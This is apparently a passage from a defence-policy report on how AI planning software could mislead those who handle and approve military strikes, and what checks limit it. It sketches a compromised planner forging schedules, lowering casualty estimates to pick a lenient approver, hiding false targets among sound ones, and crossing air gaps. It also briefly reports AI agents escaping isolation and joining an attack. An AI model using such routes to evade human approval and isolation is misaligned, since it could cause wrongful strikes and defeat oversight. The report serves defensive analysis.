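| Aircraft's radar navigator | Check all twelve missiles | Checked one, on the pylon with the dummies |

One person, the head of the shop that prepared the missiles, did raise the alarm. She told a supervisor by telephone that the pylon had never been through her shop. The supervisor did not find the pylon on his schedule and called the team at the shelter, where a colleague told him he had the wrong schedule. He then found the pylon on another schedule and a whiteboard, and let the move go ahead without calling her back. The whiteboard had been copied from a meeting that used the faulty slides, so it was not independent evidence.

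The team also failed to notice that the nuclear pylon lacked the two sheets of paper reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE" that Minot used to mark dummy loads. Security cameras photographed both pylons on their way to the aircraft.

The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew to Barksdale on 30 August, where a ground crew followed the rules and found the warheads. According to Kristensen's *The Minot Investigations*, the Air Force had lost track of them for 36 hours. Raaberg found that the aircrew never supplied the missiles with power and could not have armed or launched them, but could have dropped them in an emergency.

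Raaberg interviewed more than 70 witnesses and blamed failures of training, discipline, supervision and leadership. Bomber crews had focused on conventional war for years. Their initial course covered nuclear operations in a three-hour computer lesson, and none of the pilots or navigators on the flight had ever touched a real cruise missile of this kind. Some members of the squadron thought checking a few weapons was enough.

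The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, put more weight on the slow weakening of the rules. Crews once signed for each weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands. The Air Force had dropped this for bomber weapons because they normally moved only within a base, but kept it for missile warheads. Inspectors had not caught the decline. Minot had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996, though it failed another in 2003. Two months before the flight, a two-person team failed a surprise test of the same shelter checks, and one member was on duty in the same role on 29 August.

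The Board recommended bringing back the signatures and never storing nuclear and dummy payloads together. The Air Force's current manual requires nuclear load crews to learn a custody transfer form. Raaberg had found that this form had been on the books since 1978 but was apparently unused. According to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*, a later Board review found progress but also serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections.

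At Minot, the handling team, the tow drivers, the crew chief and the aircrew each had a payload check to make before take-off. All four checks failed from a common cause, the belief that the missiles were dummies. A planner that could write the schedule could create the same belief on purpose and get warheads moved without forging a nuclear order.

### American custody in NATO

The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war. Outside analysts estimate that about 100 are stored in underground vaults at air bases in several countries. American custody units guard them. In 1960 the only guard could be one young soldier with a rifle, which led to the first permissive action links (PALs).

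In 1996 the Department of Defense set out how an American custody unit hands over a nuclear bomb to an allied squadron. NATO's senior commanders give the squadron its mission, while American commanders separately authorise the custody unit to transfer and release the weapon. The custody unit hands over the bomb only after a valid nuclear control order has arrived by both routes. Transfer and release are separate permissions that normally arrive together. If only the transfer order had arrived, the bomb could be with the squadron but still in American custody. The requirement for positive control is the same in a crisis or war.

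A forged message to either the allied squadron or the Americans would therefore not be enough to launch a nuclear strike, because the Americans hold the bombs and the ally provides the pilots. An allied government could also refuse to let its aircraft fly. But a genuine order based on false intelligence would pass through both the American and allied channels. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35A fighters to join this arrangement, so its air force will again depend on American custodians for nuclear bombs.

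### Warheads stored apart from missiles

If a country stores its nuclear warheads away from its missiles, people must take a warhead out of storage, move it under guard and attach it to a missile before any launch. This can take hours, and other governments might see the preparations.

China, India and Pakistan have relied on this practice, but it is weakening in China and India. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads in central storage, away from the missile brigades. Since 2024, yearly estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have listed about 24 Chinese warheads as deployed with missiles or at bases with operational forces. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. That figure does not show how many of them have warheads, but a missile meant to launch on warning of an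 attack needs its warhead already attached.

In India, civilian scientists long held the nuclear parts of the weapons while the armed forces held the missiles. Its newer Agni missiles travel in sealed canisters, which protect them and allow a quicker launch. SIPRI judged in 2025 that India might be moving towards keeping some warheads attached to missiles in peacetime. Missile submarines are another reason to do so, since a crew at sea cannot collect a warhead from a store on land.

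Analysts still believe that Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from its delivery systems, as the brigadier told Agnew. Deciding when to bring the two together is hard. Pakistan has short-range missiles meant for use against invading troops, and these would be useless if their warheads were still in a distant store when the troops arrived. Its leaders would have to send the warheads forward early in a crisis, acting on intelligence that a compromised planner might have supplied.

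Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems carries the risk of theft that worried Agnew. A warhead on the road is also easier to attack than one in a silo, and a country that fears a surprise strike may not have hours to spare for loading. A government that gives up separate storage can launch faster, but it loses a physical barrier that no code or message can remove.

### What handlers can notice

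Handlers are good at catching a mismatch between a weapon and its paperwork. At Minot the shop chief knew which pylons had passed through her shop, and the crew at Barksdale found the warheads by looking through the windows. Both had direct knowledge of the objects that did not depend on a schedule.

A bomb has no mark that identifies its target. According to Haynes, the regional commander's headquarters decides which munitions each F-16 needs, and a supervisor on the flight line tells the crews. Jones writes that B-1 bombers in Afghanistan and Iraq often carried a standard mix so that troops who met the enemy could call on an aircraft already in the air, which means the target might not have existed when the crew loaded the bombs.

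Handlers often learn from the news what their bombs hit. One airman at Al Udeid told Hodgman that "12 hours later we see it on TV". In March 2026, sailors on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln wrote their names on bombs meant for Iran (Stassis, 2026, *Bombs headed for Iran in Operation Epic Fury don names of US*). They knew the country, but they could not tell by looking at a bomb whether it was meant for a missile site or a school.

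Refusing to load munitions on moral or legal grounds depends on knowing where they are going or how they will be used. In 1920 London dockers refused to load the Jolly George, a ship taking arms to Poland for its war against Soviet Russia, after seeing crates marked as munitions for Poland. In June 2025 French dockers near Marseille refused to load machine-gun parts bound for Israel. Both groups knew where the cargo was going, and as civilians they could stop work without facing a court martial. American service members must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but they have no reason to think that an order to put two guided bombs on an F-16 is clearly unlawful.

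The assembly crew could not detect a false strike from the number of bombs requested either. Daily output at Al Udeid ranged from 24 to 66 bombs, so ten extra for invented targets would have looked like part of an ordinary busy day. The request would reach the assembly shop through the usual software, and only the reason for the strike would be false.

Handlers are therefore a strong check on unusual physical acts, such as moving a nuclear weapon or loading a type the unit rarely uses, but a weak check on ordinary strikes against the wrong place. Their work also takes time, which gives someone with independent evidence a chance to cancel the mission.

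The Minot incident suggests comparing the tracking software with the schedule before each move. The software listed the warheads while the schedule listed dummies, and anyone who had compared the two would have stopped the move. This check works against a compromised planner as long as the planner can alter only one of the records. If both records are in one connected system, a person reading the label on the weapon is the only independent check left.

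A planner could also use the paperwork to prevent a lawful strike. If it changed the recorded expiry dates, crews might take apart and rebuild good bombs unnecessarily. If it sent the wrong tail kits to a base, aircraft could sit on the ground waiting for the right ones. These faults would look like everyday supply problems, and handlers would probably work around them, but perhaps not in time.

### Fewer hands between the order and the launch

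People still build American bombs by hand. *A Booming Legacy* (Wallace, 2026) describes students at the munitions school assembling more than 1,000 live munitions over four days on roller-based assembly lines. Robots do not appear to load combat aircraft in routine service anywhere. Artillery loading is more automated. Sweden's Archer gun has an automatic magazine of 21 shells, so its crew can load and fire from inside an armoured cab, though soldiers still refill the magazine.

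Aircraft loading has so far changed in speed and in who does the work. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Load ‘er up!* shows a crew in Florida in June 2025 arming an F-35A in a "hot" turnaround, in which crews rearm and refuel the jet while it is running. The Air Force's January 2025 memorandum created a lighter kind of training, open to some mechanics from other trades, so that small teams can work from scattered airfields. This training does not replace full certification. Both changes make sense for a force that expects missile attacks on its bases, but they mean that crews have less time, and perhaps less experience, to notice that something is wrong.

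Launch containers remove more of the handling. Crews at a factory or depot seal a missile in a canister that serves as both packaging and launch tube, and nobody needs to touch the missile again before firing. The US Navy has put four ship-type launch cells into a standard-sized shipping container, and in 2021 an uncrewed ship fired a missile from one. In 2025 the US Marines took a launcher with two anti-ship missiles to the Philippines, mounted on a driverless truck that Marines operate remotely. The United States first used cheap one-way attack drones in combat during the Iran campaign. These drones have built-in warheads, so they need no crew to load bombs.

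On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia and hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. The trucks parked near the bases, one of which was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine said it used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed.

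The operation needed many people to pack the drones and drive the trucks, but by most accounts the drivers thought they were delivering cabins. Nobody at the launch sites had to know about the attack or agree to it, and once the trucks were in place, the remaining steps were carried out over a radio link. Software that controlled such a link would face no physical barrier to carrying out those steps.

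The owner of a containerized launcher can fit it with a safety device that someone must release by hand on site, such as a pin or a manual lock like the one at a Minuteman silo. The person releasing it would need to confirm the order independently of the network that sends the launch command. Commanders have a serious reason to do without the device, since the main attraction of these launchers is that nobody has to stand beside one when the enemy shoots back.

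## Human approval of strikes that software has planned

Handlers cannot tell whether a bomb is going to the right place, so the main protection against an attack on the wrong target is the approval of each strike. The approver may only have to click a button, and the protection depends on how well they have judged the strike before doing so.

### Who proposes, who checks and who approves

American practice divides a planned strike among people with different jobs, but planning software can now contribute to each of them.

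| Step | Who does it | What they decide | What software can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Intelligence analysts and targeting staff | Whether a site is worth attacking | The site, its coordinates and its priority |
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies | Whether the intelligence is accurate | Images, records and summaries |
| Validation | Targeting staff, with a military lawyer's advice | Whether an attack would be lawful and within orders | Comparison with the no-strike list, which covers places such as schools and hospitals |
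| Damage estimate | Specially trained analysts | How many civilians the attack might kill | Population figures and blast models |
| Approval | The release authority, usually a commander | Whether to attack | The file the commander reads |
| Firing | An aircraft, ship or launcher crew | Whether conditions have changed | Coordinates and timing |

A commander decides whether to strike, with advice from a lawyer. One commander cannot approve every strike in a large war, so rules of engagement delegate the authority in advance. These orders state which targets forces may attack, how sure they must be of a target's identity, and how much risk to civilians each rank may accept. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that the Israeli military had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. Rules of engagement also let a controller on the ground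 clear a pilot to bomb within minutes when troops are under fire. The controller can often see the enemy, unlike most people who approve strikes from a headquarters.

When expected casualties determine who must approve a strike, the casualty estimate needs protection as well as the approval, because compromised planning software could change the estimate to select its approver. Suppose a major may approve strikes expected to kill up to five civilians, and a general must approve the rest. If the software estimates 25 deaths, the plan goes to the general, but if it estimates four, the same plan goes to the major, along with dozens of other plans.

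### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every engagement. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input.

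Weapons that choose their own targets normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need this review. A cruise missile aimed at coordinates that software proposed counts as semi-autonomous if a person accepted the proposal. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which on a plain reading leaves out most planning software. Its requirement that trained staff be able to inspect and audit data sources therefore applies to the missile but not to the program that proposed the target.

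This gap is large because SIPRI (2025) found that autonomous weapons and AI that advises on targets both affect the human role in targeting decisions. Military leaders draw a firmer line. One commander quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguished "AI supporting the kill chain" from AI controlling it. A defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe practice, but the directive's text does not require a human in the loop.

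The text may soon change. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026 in a memorandum, NSPM-11, which Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as an order to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had earlier warned that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the military will want reliable weapons whatever the new text says, but he would still like Congress to put the human role into law.

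The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the same, and pointed out to Congress that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would partly address this. According to Liang, it would require that operators be able to supervise a system, step in and take manual control, and that the system record its target selection data and logic. Those records would help investigators after a bad strike, but the approver would need them beforehand. The draft would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, again without explaining what that means.

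The House committee's version would address the gap more directly by ordering the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". A separate bill, reported in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would write human oversight into federal law. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would make the Pentagon report whether any AI tool in the Iran strikes had selected targets or authorised attacks without a person's confirmation. None of these proposals appears to be law yet.

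### Too little time

Approval can fail because the approver has no time to examine the evidence. It can also fail when there is plenty of time, because every map, image and summary comes from the planning software and repeats the same error. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved both problems.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The crew thought it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too general, and that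 the crew's training had not covered false alarms. More time to decide would not have given the crew another source to check the computer's classification against.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander had ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

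Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war, so two of their eleven engagements killed friendly aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later blamed part of the problem on a largely automatic operating style in which operators were trained to trust the software. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If every sortie had passed a Patriot battery and the computer had mistaken only one in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong nearly half the time.

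Warnings about speed have since shifted from air defence to attack. On 16 September 2026, five witnesses, including Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, testified at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. They warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

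The commission's record includes a 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine about Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the program had marked up to 37,000 people and that they knew it was wrong in about one case in ten. Some of them spent about 20 seconds on each target, they said, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch women marked by mistake, but not men. Responsible Statecraft calls such approvals rubber-stamping. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

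American figures are less dramatic but show a similar pattern. In 2024 a senior targeting officer in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told Bloomberg that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, let him sign off on up to 80 targets an hour instead of 30, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. These times don't cover the whole review, since other staff have usually worked on a target before it reaches the person who signs.

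### Enough time and the wrong picture

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American forces watched a white car for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a drone strike. They believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack for Islamic State, but he worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law of war, and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new facts as support for an existing belief. The long surveillance did not prevent the mistake because nobody in the strike cell had the job of arguing that the driver might be harmless.

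Two cruise missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cited a reported toll of at least 175.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying American reports on the Pentagon's inquiry in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence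 database.

So the database still listed the site as military. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site for attack and that some staff at U.S. Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Some of them had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it.

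In a competing account, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame the people who let the records go stale. That is persuasive about where the error came from, but the same article points out that reviewers who had only the old information, and no comparison of new images with old ones, had little reason to doubt the target. However, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated advice to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Most of this rests on unnamed officials, since the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

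That month, the retired general David Petraeus said a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, which makes the case more worrying, because a stale label and one that a compromised planner had forged would look the same to the approver. The choice of a cruise missile also removed a chance to notice the mistake, since the crew that fires one never sees the building, while a pilot with a camera over the target might have seen the football pitch.

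### Experiments with bad advice

Controlled experiments show that people readily accept wrong advice from a machine, even when they have the means to catch it. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, had the clinical details in front of them and were free to ignore the advice. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73 percent, against 85 percent for the physicians who received sound advice.

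In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments that were closer to the military problem. Volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then gave its own opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, volunteers changed their answer in 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. The volunteers were not trained officers and the task was deliberately hard, so the exact figures may not apply in a headquarters.

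Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether knowing more about AI keeps people from relying on it too much. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If that holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave staff more trusting of AI than no course.

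In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied a mistake closer to the one at Minab. Students monitored simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid and some without. Those with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97 percent of the same events. The students with the aid had come to assume that no alert meant no problem, much as staff at Central Command reportedly did.

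### Mistakes that software could have caught

People also kill the wrong people when software has not planned the strike. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger's case for human judgment, begins with a platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told their captain that it was descending towards them.

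The best argument for software is the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. The aircraft had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list. About a minute before it fired, the crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters that did have the list, but nobody there realised they matched the hospital's. A computer would have found the match at once. A program that compared targets with the positions of friendly troops might also have stopped the bomb that fell on American soldiers near Kandahar in 2001.

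Whether targeting software has reduced harm is much less clear. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. The figures come from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and are set out in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The numbers do not show that Maven caused the increase, though they undercut any claim that it visibly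 made strikes safer.

In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said the three were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected that account. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to judge in a hurry who was inside.

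Software of the Kunduz kind can only warn against a strike, so its mistakes mostly cause delays. Its main danger is that staff stop doing their own checks once they have it. By contrast, an error in software that proposes targets can cause a strike. A force could use both kinds, but the warning software should not take its data from the targeting software, or a false record would mislead both.

### Making approval harder to fool

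The most direct way to correct false information about a target is to check a source outside the planning software. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong because of bad records. Reviewers who reread those records will catch almost none of the errors. If a fresh image of each site exposes four errors in five, four wrong targets remain. An equally effective, independent check of local maps and school registers would leave about one. Reviewers must fetch the image themselves, since compromised planning software could attach an old one to the file. The 2019 note about Minab was in a separate system that planning software could not have altered, but nobody who approved the strike seems to have looked there.

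A second team helps if it starts from different material. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that pairs of people were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction. The two-person rule has a similar weakness when both people receive the same false order. Training that described the errors made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. A team could do better if it received the raw images without the planner's label and had to answer "what is this building?" instead of "is this a naval base?". After the Kabul strike, the inspector general recommended having people whose job is to challenge the strike cell's assumptions. Central Command had specialists in civilian harm, but Bloomberg found that they did not assess the Minab site, which it linked partly to staff cuts.

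Limits on approval speed would give approvers more time to check each target. If an approver had to spend at least ten minutes on each one, one person could handle 72 in a twelve-hour shift, and 1,000 targets in a day would need 14 approvers, a small number for a campaign of that size. A limit would also stop compromised planning software from hiding one false target among hundreds of sound ones late in a shift. Commanders can reasonably object that a missile launcher may move within minutes, or fire while an approver waits. Forces could exempt such targets, but the planning software must not decide which targets are urgent. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the UN, goes further and calls for a moratorium on AI-based targeting.

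Planting errors in strike plans tests whether approvers are still paying attention. Airports already do something similar by projecting false images of weapons into baggage scans. Experiments support the practice, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Approvers who almost never see a false target work under conditions like the latter. To show with 95 percent confidence that an approver misses fewer than one error in 20, testers would need the approver to catch 59 planted errors in a row, which would take about a month of shifts at two or three errors a day.

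The test cases must come from people outside the planning layer, because a planner that could recognise them could behave well only on those. If an approver accepts a planted target, a separate safeguard must withdraw it before it reaches a weapon. If the safeguard failed, the force could attack a real place that its own testers had deliberately mislabelled.

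## Separation between planning networks and weapon controls

After a commander approves a strike, the target data have to get from the computer that planned it to the one that controls the weapon. A compromised planning computer can send commands on any network it reaches. If the two computers are not connected, it can only produce false plans that people might carry to the weapon's computer. Armed forces separate the computers in several ways, which differ in what they let through.

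### Air gaps, one-way links, filters and typists

An air-gapped computer has no connection to outside networks, so no command can reach it by wire or radio. But weapon computers need maps, target data and new software, and people bring these in on discs, drives or laptops, along with anything hidden in the files. An air gap works best for secrets that never have to be transferred in a file. According to Borja, the president's authorisation code allegedly exists only in physical form, not on any computer.

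A one-way link commonly uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. It has no hardware for sending a reply, so software cannot reverse the flow. If the link runs from the weapon to the planners, staff can see the weapon's position and faults, but a compromised planning system cannot send anything back through it. A link running towards the weapon would let in anything the planning system sends.

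Military rules often favour data flowing inward, toward the weapon controls, because they were written to protect secrets. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a model for the US Air Force under which data may move from a less secret network to a more secret one, but not back. Kenneth Biba pointed out in 1977 that protecting data from corruption requires the opposite, keeping data from less trusted sources out of more trusted ones. If the planning software runs on a less secret network than the weapon, the secrecy rule lets it send data to the weapon, which Biba's rule forbids.

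A filter, which armed forces call a guard, passes only fixed types of message, such as one containing a target's coordinates, a weapon type and a time. It discards everything else, which makes it hard to smuggle in a program. It can also reject impossible values, but it cannot detect a false target that looks normal. For example, a filter that blocks targets outside a square 100 kilometres on each side would still pass a message naming any of the 10 billion one-square-metre spots inside it.

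The oldest way to move data from a planning network to weapon controls is for a person to read it from one screen and type it into another. Only the typed characters cross, so hidden code does not. Retyping is slow and introduces mistakes. If a typist gets one keystroke in 500 wrong (an illustrative figure) and a set of coordinates takes 20 digits, about one target in 25 will contain an error, though check digits would catch most of these. The typist might question a target in the middle of a lake, but has no reason to question a wrong target that looks plausible.

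### Infections that crossed the gap

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz turned up on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. According to Borja, American officials thought an authorised user had probably broken the rules by plugging in an infected USB drive. The Pentagon banned USB drives on all its networks for more than a year.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers had no internet connection. Israel and the United States allegedly built the program, which interfered with the machines while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the staff had no reason to step in.

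The air gap at Natanz still made the attack harder. A program that has crossed a gap usually gets no further instructions, so its developers must know in advance what equipment it will find. Stuxnet's developers evidently knew the plant's machinery in detail. A compromised planner would face the same difficulty and lose much of its ability to adapt. But it might already have the information it needed, because planning software often holds technical data about the weapons it assigns.

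Isolation can also fail because someone set it up wrongly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error left a supposed simulation connected to the internet. A month earlier, the evaluator METR described supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that communicated with one another and joined an attack on an outside company.

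The Defense Science Board warned in 2013 that "the adversary is in our networks" and reported that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of the American nuclear arsenal. In 2017 it called for a yearly assessment of the nuclear force against the most capable attackers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, has since found that its years of assessments support the assumption that adversaries have already breached defence networks. A weapon that relies on a clean planning network therefore depends on an assumption that the Pentagon's own testers reject.

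### What auditors found in 2018, and what has changed

The best-known public evidence about the weapons themselves comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers found weaknesses that could defeat the mission in nearly all the major weapon systems they examined. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team could watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system.

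Operators often failed to notice intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team forced a system to restart, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. A third system had an intrusion alarm that was always red, so its users had learned to ignore it.

Several officials told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems because the weapons typically had no direct internet connection. GAO responded that radio and radar receivers also take in outside data, and that a weapon may connect to another system, such as an electrical system, that does reach the internet. One weapon kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access.

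These results are dated. They describe systems that were still in development, whose makers may have fixed some of the faults before delivery, and they mostly reflect policies from before about 2014, when the Pentagon began to take the problem seriously. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found more testing, more guidance and better access to experts. But contracts were still weak, and three of the five programmes it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when the Pentagon signed them. The Air Force already had guidance on writing such requirements, and the Army issued its own in 2022. The Navy expects to finish guidance for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after GAO asked for it.

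GAO's latest follow-up, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), found uneven progress. Fewer major programmes completed cyber assessments before the relevant milestone than in the previous year. Among programmes on a fast track meant to take five years or less, only 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments in time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 a year earlier. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every request, even one from inside its own network. Some said this was because they had no network connection, much as officials had argued in 2018.

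DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 6 of 12 tested systems as able to survive attack, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. The other six fell short mainly in cybersecurity. The improvement may be luck, since a group of 12 would do at least this well about one time in eight even if the underlying rate had not changed. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that fairly simple cyberattacks delivered by radio critically disrupted missions. An air gap around the wired network would not prevent such attacks.

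The office that produces this evidence has also shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later, and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some entries on the list were merged. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A future drop in reported weaknesses could therefore result from reduced oversight.

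### Why armed forces are joining the networks

Despite these findings, the Pentagon is connecting its planning and weapon systems more closely, mainly to save time. In machine-to-machine tasking, one computer sends another a target or an order in a form it can use directly. Army officials said a 2020 exercise cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A missile launcher driving away at 40 kilometres an hour would cover about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes and about 220 metres in 20 seconds.

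Several programmes aim at this kind of speed. The Joint Fires Network is meant to share targeting data among the services so that one can fire at what another has found. DOT&E completed two reports on it for Congress in fiscal 2025. The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army is building Next Generation Command and Control. DOT&E wants test ranges that can connect sensors to weapons "across domains, networks, and classifications", because the forces expect to fight that way.

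The time saved comes partly from removing people. The table follows a typical artillery mission.

| Human step | What replaces it | What the person might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst phones or messages a target to the guns' headquarters | The target appears there automatically | A target that the analyst doubts |
| An operator retypes the coordinates | The message fills in the fields | A location that makes no sense |
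| The receiver reads the coordinates back aloud | The computer sends an acknowledgement | A number that changed on the way |
| An officer chooses which unit fires | Software ranks the units, and the officer accepts one | A unit with friendly troops in its line of fire |

Some of these manual steps are worth removing, because machines copy digits more reliably than tired people do and a retyping error can send a shell to the wrong place. Links can also provide information that an isolated crew, like the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, would lack. The Army's newer air defence network is designed to give launcher crews data from distant radars, which could help them recognise a friendly aircraft.

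Each manual step removed between planning networks and weapon controls was also a point where a person saw the order, and each new link gives a compromised planner another route to the weapon. An automatic acknowledgement confirms that the coordinates arrived unchanged. Reading them aloud to another person does this too, and that person might also recognise the location as a village.

Systems developed quickly can lack basic security controls. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an Army memo that rated an early version of Next Generation Command and Control as very high risk, because the Army could not control which users saw which data or verify that the software was secure. Army officials said they had since dealt with the problems. Although these problems surfaced in a prototype and not in a war, the prototype was meant to connect systems that an air gap would have kept apart.

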